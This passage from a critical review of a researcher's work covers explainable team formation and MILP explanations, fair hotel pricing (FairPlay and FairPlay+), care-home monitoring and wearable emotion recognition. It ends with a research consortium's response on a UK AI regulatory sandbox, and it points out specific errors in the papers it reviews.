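Georgara presents her explainer as a wrapper that fits existing team formation algorithms without changing them. Golzadeh, Golab and Szlichta disagree in *Explaining Expert Search and Team Formation Systems with ExES* (2024). They cite her 2022 paper as the only earlier work they know of on explaining team formation, and describe it as specific to integer programming and limited to contrastive explanations, which they say compare the chosen teams with random ones.

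They are right that the explanations are only contrastive, but wrong about the random teams. Georgara compares the original allocation with the best one the algorithm can find under the user's constraint. The design also doesn't depend on integer programming. Many team formation algorithms get each possible team's score from a separate function, and the wrapper changes that score to zero for any team that violates the user's constraint. If the algorithm multiplies the scores of all the teams, one such team makes the whole allocation's score zero, so the algorithm avoids it. The misunderstanding is natural, since Georgara's only experiment with the explainer used an integer linear program.

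The method is less general than "any algorithm" suggests. It requires access to the scoring function and knowledge of how the algorithm combines the scores. For individual answers, it must also be able to calculate each member's contribution. Georgara acknowledges that the method does not work with algorithms that lack such a function, and warns that solving a large problem several times may be impractical.

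Even her own integer program needs a different penalty. It adds 1 to every score before taking logarithms, so a zero no longer makes the whole product zero. Suppose the best allocation that respects the user's constraint has two teams with scores of 0.2, and another allocation violates the constraint and has scores of 0 (after the penalty) and 0.9. With the original product, the first allocation scores higher, by 0.04 to 0. After adding 1 to each score, the second scores higher, by 1.9 to 1.44. Georgara does say that the penalty must suit the way the algorithm combines scores, and a large negative number would work here, but then someone has to adapt the wrapper to each algorithm.

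Another problem is that Edu2Com, her faster algorithm, might find a better allocation after the user adds a constraint. An exact solver can't, but Edu2Com searches partly at random and may have missed the best allocation the first time. The comparison would then show that the user was right to object. The thesis lists the explainer as part of IIIA-CSIC's Eduteams platform but reports no test of it there.

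ExES needs no scoring function because it treats the system as a black box. It changes a person's skills, collaborators or the search terms, and checks whether that person enters or leaves the team. In one example, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani was not in the team for the query "social graph pattern mining". Adding the skills "community" and "discovery" to his profile would have put him in and removed Marko Grobelnik. This helps someone decide what to learn next, whereas Georgara's method shows what everyone else would lose under a different decision. ExES also has to rerun the system many times. In a network of 17,630 researchers, finding skills that would get an outsider into a team took about three minutes on average. Golzadeh and colleagues leave a user study to future work too.

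### Reasons instead of percentages

After moving to Southampton, Georgara returned to the subject with three researchers from IIIA-CSIC. Their paper, *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa et al., 2025), criticizes the 2022 method for giving numerical reasons and covering only one kind of problem. It presents X-MILP, a method that applies to any mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may be fractions.

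X-MILP also turns the user's question into a constraint, but it then requires the result to be at least as good as the original optimum, rather than looking for an alternative solution. If no solution satisfies all the constraints, X-MILP searches for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, a set of constraints that can't all hold at once but could if any one of them were dropped.

For example, suppose that plastering a room takes two days and painting it takes one, so the job takes three days at best. The owner asks why the plastering can't finish on day 3 instead of day 2. Three constraints conflict:

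- The plastering finishes on day 3.
- The painting takes a day and starts after the plastering.
- The whole job takes at most three days.

Any two of these are compatible without the third. A rule about when the electrician comes does not contribute to the conflict, so the explanation leaves it out.

The paper's example is a project with 30 activities and four shared resources, which takes at least 43 units of time. A user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. X-MILP requires activity 24 to finish by time 40 and the project by time 43, then looks for the constraints that conflict. It draws these as a graph, with each constraint in plain language, to show how they are connected.

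A problem can contain many such conflicts, so a question may have several correct explanations of different lengths. Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend looking for the shortest. If another equally good solution gives the user what she wants, there is no conflict to find, and the right answer is that the program chose between solutions of equal quality.

They tested X-MILP on scheduling problems and on auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. Most explanations took less than 60 seconds to compute, even though the problems are hard to solve. The method's main advance is that it gives reasons such as "The painting can't start until the plaster is finished." The owner can check this reason and interpret it much more easily than a percentage fall in a product of scores.

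X-MILP covers a wider range of problems than the 2022 method but a narrower range of algorithms. It relies on knowing the optimum, which Edu2Com can't guarantee, so "specific to integer programming" would describe it more fairly than the earlier method. It may also be less useful to students. In Georgara's integer program, each variable represents a complete team that already has a score, and the constraints don't include skills or personality. A conflict could show that the classmates Bob wants are needed on other teams, but he would still need a comparison like the one in the thesis to learn why one team scores higher than another.

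### VALAWAI and moral values

Georgara's work on explanation overlapped with two European projects on trustworthy AI. According to her website, she took part from September 2020 to December 2022 in TAILOR, a research network that aims to make AI systems safe and transparent by combining learning, optimisation and reasoning. From May to December 2023, while working as a software engineer at IIIA-CSIC, she took part in VALAWAI, which aims to build a toolbox for "value-aware" AI. The toolbox is based on a framework for moral decision-making and a software architecture inspired by the Global Neuronal Workspace, a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its parts.

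Her part in VALAWAI is hard to establish. Her website lists the project without describing her tasks, and her thesis names it only as a source of funding. None of the 15 publications on the website has a title about moral values. The thesis models what people can do, what they are like and whom or what they prefer, but not what they consider right or wrong. The closest her work comes to a moral value is fairness, the subject of a 2024 paper on hotel prices.

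## Fair hotel pricing, care technology and AI policy: work since 2024

RAi UK, which Ramchurn leads, supports research, skills training and policy advice intended to make AI benefit everyone, according to the University of Southampton's *AI UK*. Georgara has recently worked on explaining the decisions of machine-learning classifiers, designing mechanisms for expanding power grids with renewable energy, and pricing hotel rooms in places that suffer from overtourism, according to her RAi UK profile.

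The hotel research began before Georgara moved to Southampton. A 2023 workshop paper outlined the idea, and *FairPlay* (2024) developed it in full. Georgara and Errikos Streviniotis, who also led the work on ε-MC nets, contributed equally to *FairPlay*, with Chalkiadakis in Crete and Filippo Bistaffa at IIIA-CSIC as co-authors. VALAWAI funded Georgara's share of the work, according to the funding note, so the paper is the clearest evidence of what she did in that project.

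### What makes a hotel price fair?

Hotels in popular destinations often raise their rates sharply when demand is high, sometimes to four times the usual level. Visitors who can't afford this turn to short-term rentals such as Airbnb. Landlords then take homes off the long-term market, and residents' rents go up. Hotels can also be treated unfairly, because a hotel that rarely appears on a booking site will get few guests from it. Streviniotis and colleagues therefore consider fairness to both guests and hotels. The effect on residents is part of the paper's motivation, but its definition of fairness doesn't include them.

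The definition relies on a room's "power", a number that reflects the demand for it. Fairness to guests means that the price rises in a straight line with power. Fairness to hotels means that their profit margins and their chances of appearing on the site are proportional to power, and that every hotel appears at least once within a reasonable time. The recommended price is

price = *u* × (1 + power)

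where *u* is a minimum price that covers costs such as cleaning, maintenance and tax. A room with a power of 0.2 thus has a margin of 20%. The hotel may charge anything between *u* and the recommended price.

To calculate power, FairPlay treats the available rooms as agents in a cooperative game. It links each room to its type (single, double or triple), links the types within each hotel, and links the same type across hotels. Each link has a weight based on the share of rooms that guests have already booked. If every hotel has only one type of room, the calculation reduces to

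power = (*d* + ½*s*) / *a*

where *a* is the number of rooms the hotel has left and *d* is the share of its rooms already taken. To get *s*, one pairs the hotel with each other hotel that still has a room, works out the share of rooms taken in the two together, and adds up these shares.

Suppose hotels A and B have four double rooms each, with a minimum price of €60. A has one room left and B has three. Half of the eight rooms are taken, so *s* is 0.5 for both hotels. A's power is (0.75 + 0.25) / 1 = 1, which gives a price of €120. B's is (0.25 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.17, which gives €70.

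When each hotel has one room left, A's price is €127.50. If B then sells its last room, the link between the hotels disappears and A's price drops to €105, although A now has the only room in town. Streviniotis and colleagues intend this kind of effect, because they want to prevent a monopolist from profiteering and assume that the last hotel with a vacancy offers a worse product than the others. In this example, though, A was the more popular hotel to begin with.

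Prices can also go very high, because *s* grows with the number of hotels on the site. If A has one room left and there are ten other hotels, each half full, the formula gives A's room a power of 3.875 and a price of €292.50. That is nearly five times the minimum, even though the policy is designed to stop excessive prices. A cap would help, as would using the average across the other hotels instead of the sum.

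The Owen value, a game-theoretic method, calculates power from these links. It extends the Shapley value to agents who already belong to groups, in this case hotels. But when a game has only links between pairs, both methods give each member of a pair half of the link's weight. The two values are therefore equal here, and the grouping into hotels matters only when setting the weights.

Streviniotis and colleagues simulated 30 days of bookings using data on real hotels in Athens, Barcelona and Rome, with up to 665 rooms per city. They compared FairPlay with a fixed margin of 17%. For triple rooms in one Athens hotel, FairPlay's margin varied between 0.2% and 51.5% and was below 17% on 20 of the 30 days. The researchers conclude that a fixed margin tends to overprice these rooms, but this assumes that FairPlay's own price is the fair one. The simulation also provides little evidence about the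 peak season, because on the day with the 51.5% margin, guests had booked less than a quarter of the hotel's rooms.

The results for hotels' visibility are more convincing. FairPlay divides the number of times a hotel has appeared by the total power of its available rooms and shows the hotels with the lowest ratios. When Streviniotis and colleagues ranked the hotels by appearances and by power, the two rankings were 87% to 93% similar.

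### FairPlay+ and the incentive to charge a fair price

Hotel owners may not want an algorithm to set their prices, so *FairPlay+* (Georgara, Streviniotis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a booking site that leaves the choice to them but makes overpriced rooms less visible. Rodríguez-Aguilar and Ramchurn joined the four researchers who wrote the earlier paper, so the team spans Crete, Barcelona and Southampton. Many of the core ideas date from Chalkiadakis's TAILOR-funded research visit to IIIA-CSIC.

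The site works as follows:

1. A guest enters her dates, the features she wants in a room and her daily budget.
2. The site finds matching rooms and obtains two prices for each, the hotel's own and a fair price.
3. It adjusts each hotel's chance of appearing and recommends a selection of rooms.
4. The guest chooses a room and pays the hotel's own price.

FairPlay supplies the fair price, but the site's operator could use a different policy. Hotels that adopt the site's policy are labelled "certified-fair". The label guarantees only that the price follows that policy, so its meaning depends on the policy, and a certified room can still be expensive.

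If a hotel charges more than the fair price, the site multiplies the hotel's chance of appearing by the fair price divided by the price charged. A hotel that charges double the fair price therefore appears half as often. Hotels that charge less than the fair price keep their normal chance. Georgara and colleagues prove that, under these rules, no hotel can increase its expected income by charging something other than the fair price.

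For example, a room might cost €60 a night to provide and have a fair price of €70. At that price it has a 40% chance of appearing, and the proof assumes that the guest books any room she sees.

| | Fair price | Double the fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €70 | €140 |
| Chance of appearing | 40% | 20% |
| Expected income | €28 | €28 |
| Expected profit, if the cost arises only when a guest stays | €4 | €16 |

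The proof in *Fair Pricing for Tourism*, a summary by Georgara, Streviniotis and colleagues on Georgara's website, shows only that a hotel earns the same income from the fair price as from a higher one. The hotel therefore has no reason to prefer the fair price, though the summary calls it the "dominant strategy".

The bigger problem is in the last row, where overcharging quadruples the hotel's profit if the €60 pays for things like cleaning, which an empty room doesn't need. The proof extends to profit only if the hotel's costs are the same whether or not anyone stays. The paper's examples of costs include both cleaning fees and an employee's daily wage. Where costs depend on guests, the site could base the penalty on margins instead of prices. The hotel's margin here is eight times the fair one, so its chance of appearing would fall to 5% and its expected profit to €4.

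Real guests are less likely to book at double the price, which strengthens the case for the fair price over a higher one. But their sensitivity to price weakens the case against discounts. In the proof, a lower price can't attract more bookings, so a hotel that charges less than the fair price always loses income.

The paper's guarantee for new hotels also contains a mistake. A hotel that has never appeared has a 50% chance of appearing in each relevant search, and the paper gives its chance of appearing at least once in *x* searches as (½)^(*x*+1), which shrinks as *x* grows. The correct formula is 1 − (½)^*x*, so after three searches the chance is 7/8, not 1/16.

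Georgara and colleagues tested the site in a 30-day simulation with 48 hotels and up to 750 searches a day. Twelve hotels used FairPlay, and three other groups of twelve charged fixed margins of 17%, 40% and 50%. When all the hotels were identical, the FairPlay group earned the most over 50 runs and had the highest occupancy almost every day. When the hotels differed in size and cost, the FairPlay group earned only about as much as the 17% and 50% groups, but it served more of the visitors with the smallest budgets.

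The simulated visitors always took the cheapest room within their budget, which favours a policy that starts with low prices and raises them as rooms fill up. None of the other groups raised prices with demand to maximise revenue, the practice FairPlay+ is supposed to replace. In the second test, four of the FairPlay hotels were also low-cost, compared with two in the 50% group. This can't explain the whole advantage for poorer visitors, since the 40% group had five low-cost hotels. The simulation shows that a demand-based fair price can compete with fixed margins, but it is still unknown whether real hotels would accept it.

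### Care homes and wearable sensors

In Southampton, Georgara has also worked on technology for people who need care. She co-wrote *CareOps* (Singh, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a demonstration paper that presents a control room for staff who look after residents in several homes. Care homes may already use radar to detect falls, microphones, bed sensors and motion detectors, but each system usually sends its own alerts. Staff have to combine these alerts and decide which to answer first, and too many alarms can wear them out.

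CareOps combines the signals into a single incident with a confidence score and a short explanation, such as a radar impact and a thud followed by silence. It then ranks the open incidents by a weighted sum of severity, waiting time, the resident's risk and the confidence score. Waiting time is in seconds, so if its weight is too large, a minor alert from ten minutes ago will rank above a new fall.

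The operator decides whether to send a human carer or a small robot called Buddy, and can override the system's suggestions if she records a reason. Choosing a responder by distance, workload and skill is a small version of the allocation problem in Georgara's thesis, although the prototype uses simple rules rather than an optimiser. The demonstration used simulated homes and sensor readings, with a new incident every minute. Singh and colleagues plan a study comparing the workload, priorities and trust of professional care staff from St Monica Trust with and without AI assistance.

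In *Decision-Level Fusion for Robust Wearable Affect Recognition*, Singh, Georgara and colleagues (2026) studied how to recognise emotions from wearable sensor data. They used WESAD, a public dataset with recordings from 15 people in a neutral state, under stress or amused. Five sensors measured heart activity, skin conductance, blood volume, muscle activity and movement. The researchers compared training a single classifier on the merged measurements with training a classifier for each sensor and combining the predictions. The second method did at least as well in about 84% of cases and strictly better in about 48%. They describe these results as preliminary.

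Combining verdicts has the practical advantage that the other sensors can still produce an answer if one fails. Singh and colleagues want a verdict to count for more if the classifier is sure of it and if that classifier is generally accurate. Their weight is

weight = (1 − entropy)^F1

where entropy measures how undecided the verdict is, from 0 to 1, and F1 is the classifier's accuracy score, also from 0 to 1. The accuracy part works backwards, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. If two verdicts both have an entropy of 0.5, one from a classifier with an F1 of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.54, and one from a classifier with an F1 of 0.4 gets 0.76. Multiplying by F1 instead would give the intended effect.

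The wearables study belongs to a RAi UK project on responsible and adaptive robots. *Embodied AI in Social Spaces* (Landowska, Gomez Bergin et al., 2025), which Georgara co-wrote, gives an overview of the project. She and 13 others also wrote *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed et al., 2025), an article in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* about whether people would accept such robots. Members of the public and professionals took part in a workshop for the study. The analysis uses NASSS, a framework for studying why health technologies succeed or fail, which covers the organisation and its wider setting as well as the technology and its users.

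Both groups worried that robots would make care worse. Boudouraki and colleagues argue that acceptance also depends on tensions between the people involved and on a care home's resources, culture, procedures and regulatory obligations. Their argument complements CareOps, since even a dashboard that ranks every incident correctly could fail if no carer is free to respond.

### Advice on the AI Growth Lab

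In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox for AI across the whole economy. A regulatory sandbox temporarily relaxes certain rules so that companies can test a product in real market conditions under supervision. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence, and RAi UK invited the leaders of all its projects to contribute. *Responsible AI UK Response to the DSIT’s Call for Evidence* (2026), dated 7 January, combines their replies. Georgara is one of its nine authors, and the positions in it are those of the group.

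Some of the researchers expected the Lab to make AI modestly easier to develop or adopt, while others expected no effect. In favour of the plan, RAi UK argues that one sandbox for all sectors would help regulators coordinate and stop companies from looking for the most lenient one. A product that needs approval from several regulators could also reach the market more easily.

The proposal also carries risks, some of which mirror these benefits. Regulators with different goals may take a long time to agree, or may duplicate each other's work. If entry requirements and supervision are lax, companies can exploit the scheme while the public gains little. RAi UK also warns of "risk washing", in which a company uses its place in a sandbox to market its product as safe. Its strongest criticism is that the proposal gives no role to the people on whom companies would test their systems, even though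 those people might temporarily lose some legal protection.

RAi UK therefore recommends that affected communities help design and audit the experiments, and that citizen panels help set the Lab's standards. Four of the nine authors come from a RAi UK project that develops tools for this kind of auditing, and the response recommends those tools. These four authors have relevant expertise, but also an interest in the outcome. RAi UK also has an interest in its request to admit university start-ups, which would benefit companies from its accelerator.

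In its response, RAi UK says some laws should never be suspended, including the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act, copyright law, environmental standards, rules against financial crime and the core principles of data protection. But it would allow tests of modified product safety rules where any harm could be reversed. It also suggests that rules requiring a person to do a task could be suitable for experiments when AI does the task at least as well. Companies would remain liable for any damage, and regulators would have to be able to stop a trial immediately.

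RAi UK also doubts that suspending rules should be the first step, because companies often misunderstand the existing ones. For example, truly anonymous data falls outside UK data protection law, but many organisations treat it as personal data. Opening advice centres and hotlines before the sandbox could remove such barriers at little cost and without weakening anyone's protection.

For oversight, RAi UK wants a statutory committee of regulators and independent experts, along with public reporting. Some of its researchers would go further and have an independent body run the Lab. RAi UK also asks for assurance cases, structured arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These would help regulators and users decide how far to trust a product, but the response does not specify what evidence the cases should contain.

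RAi UK argues that even a successful trial should not let the government bypass Parliament's normal process for changing a law. It cites the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who warns that experiments in lawmaking can appear objective while politics determines how people interpret the results.

The response is weak evidence of Georgara's own views on AI governance, because it does not attribute points to individual authors. Her website lists her papers and projects but no talks or interviews on the subject.
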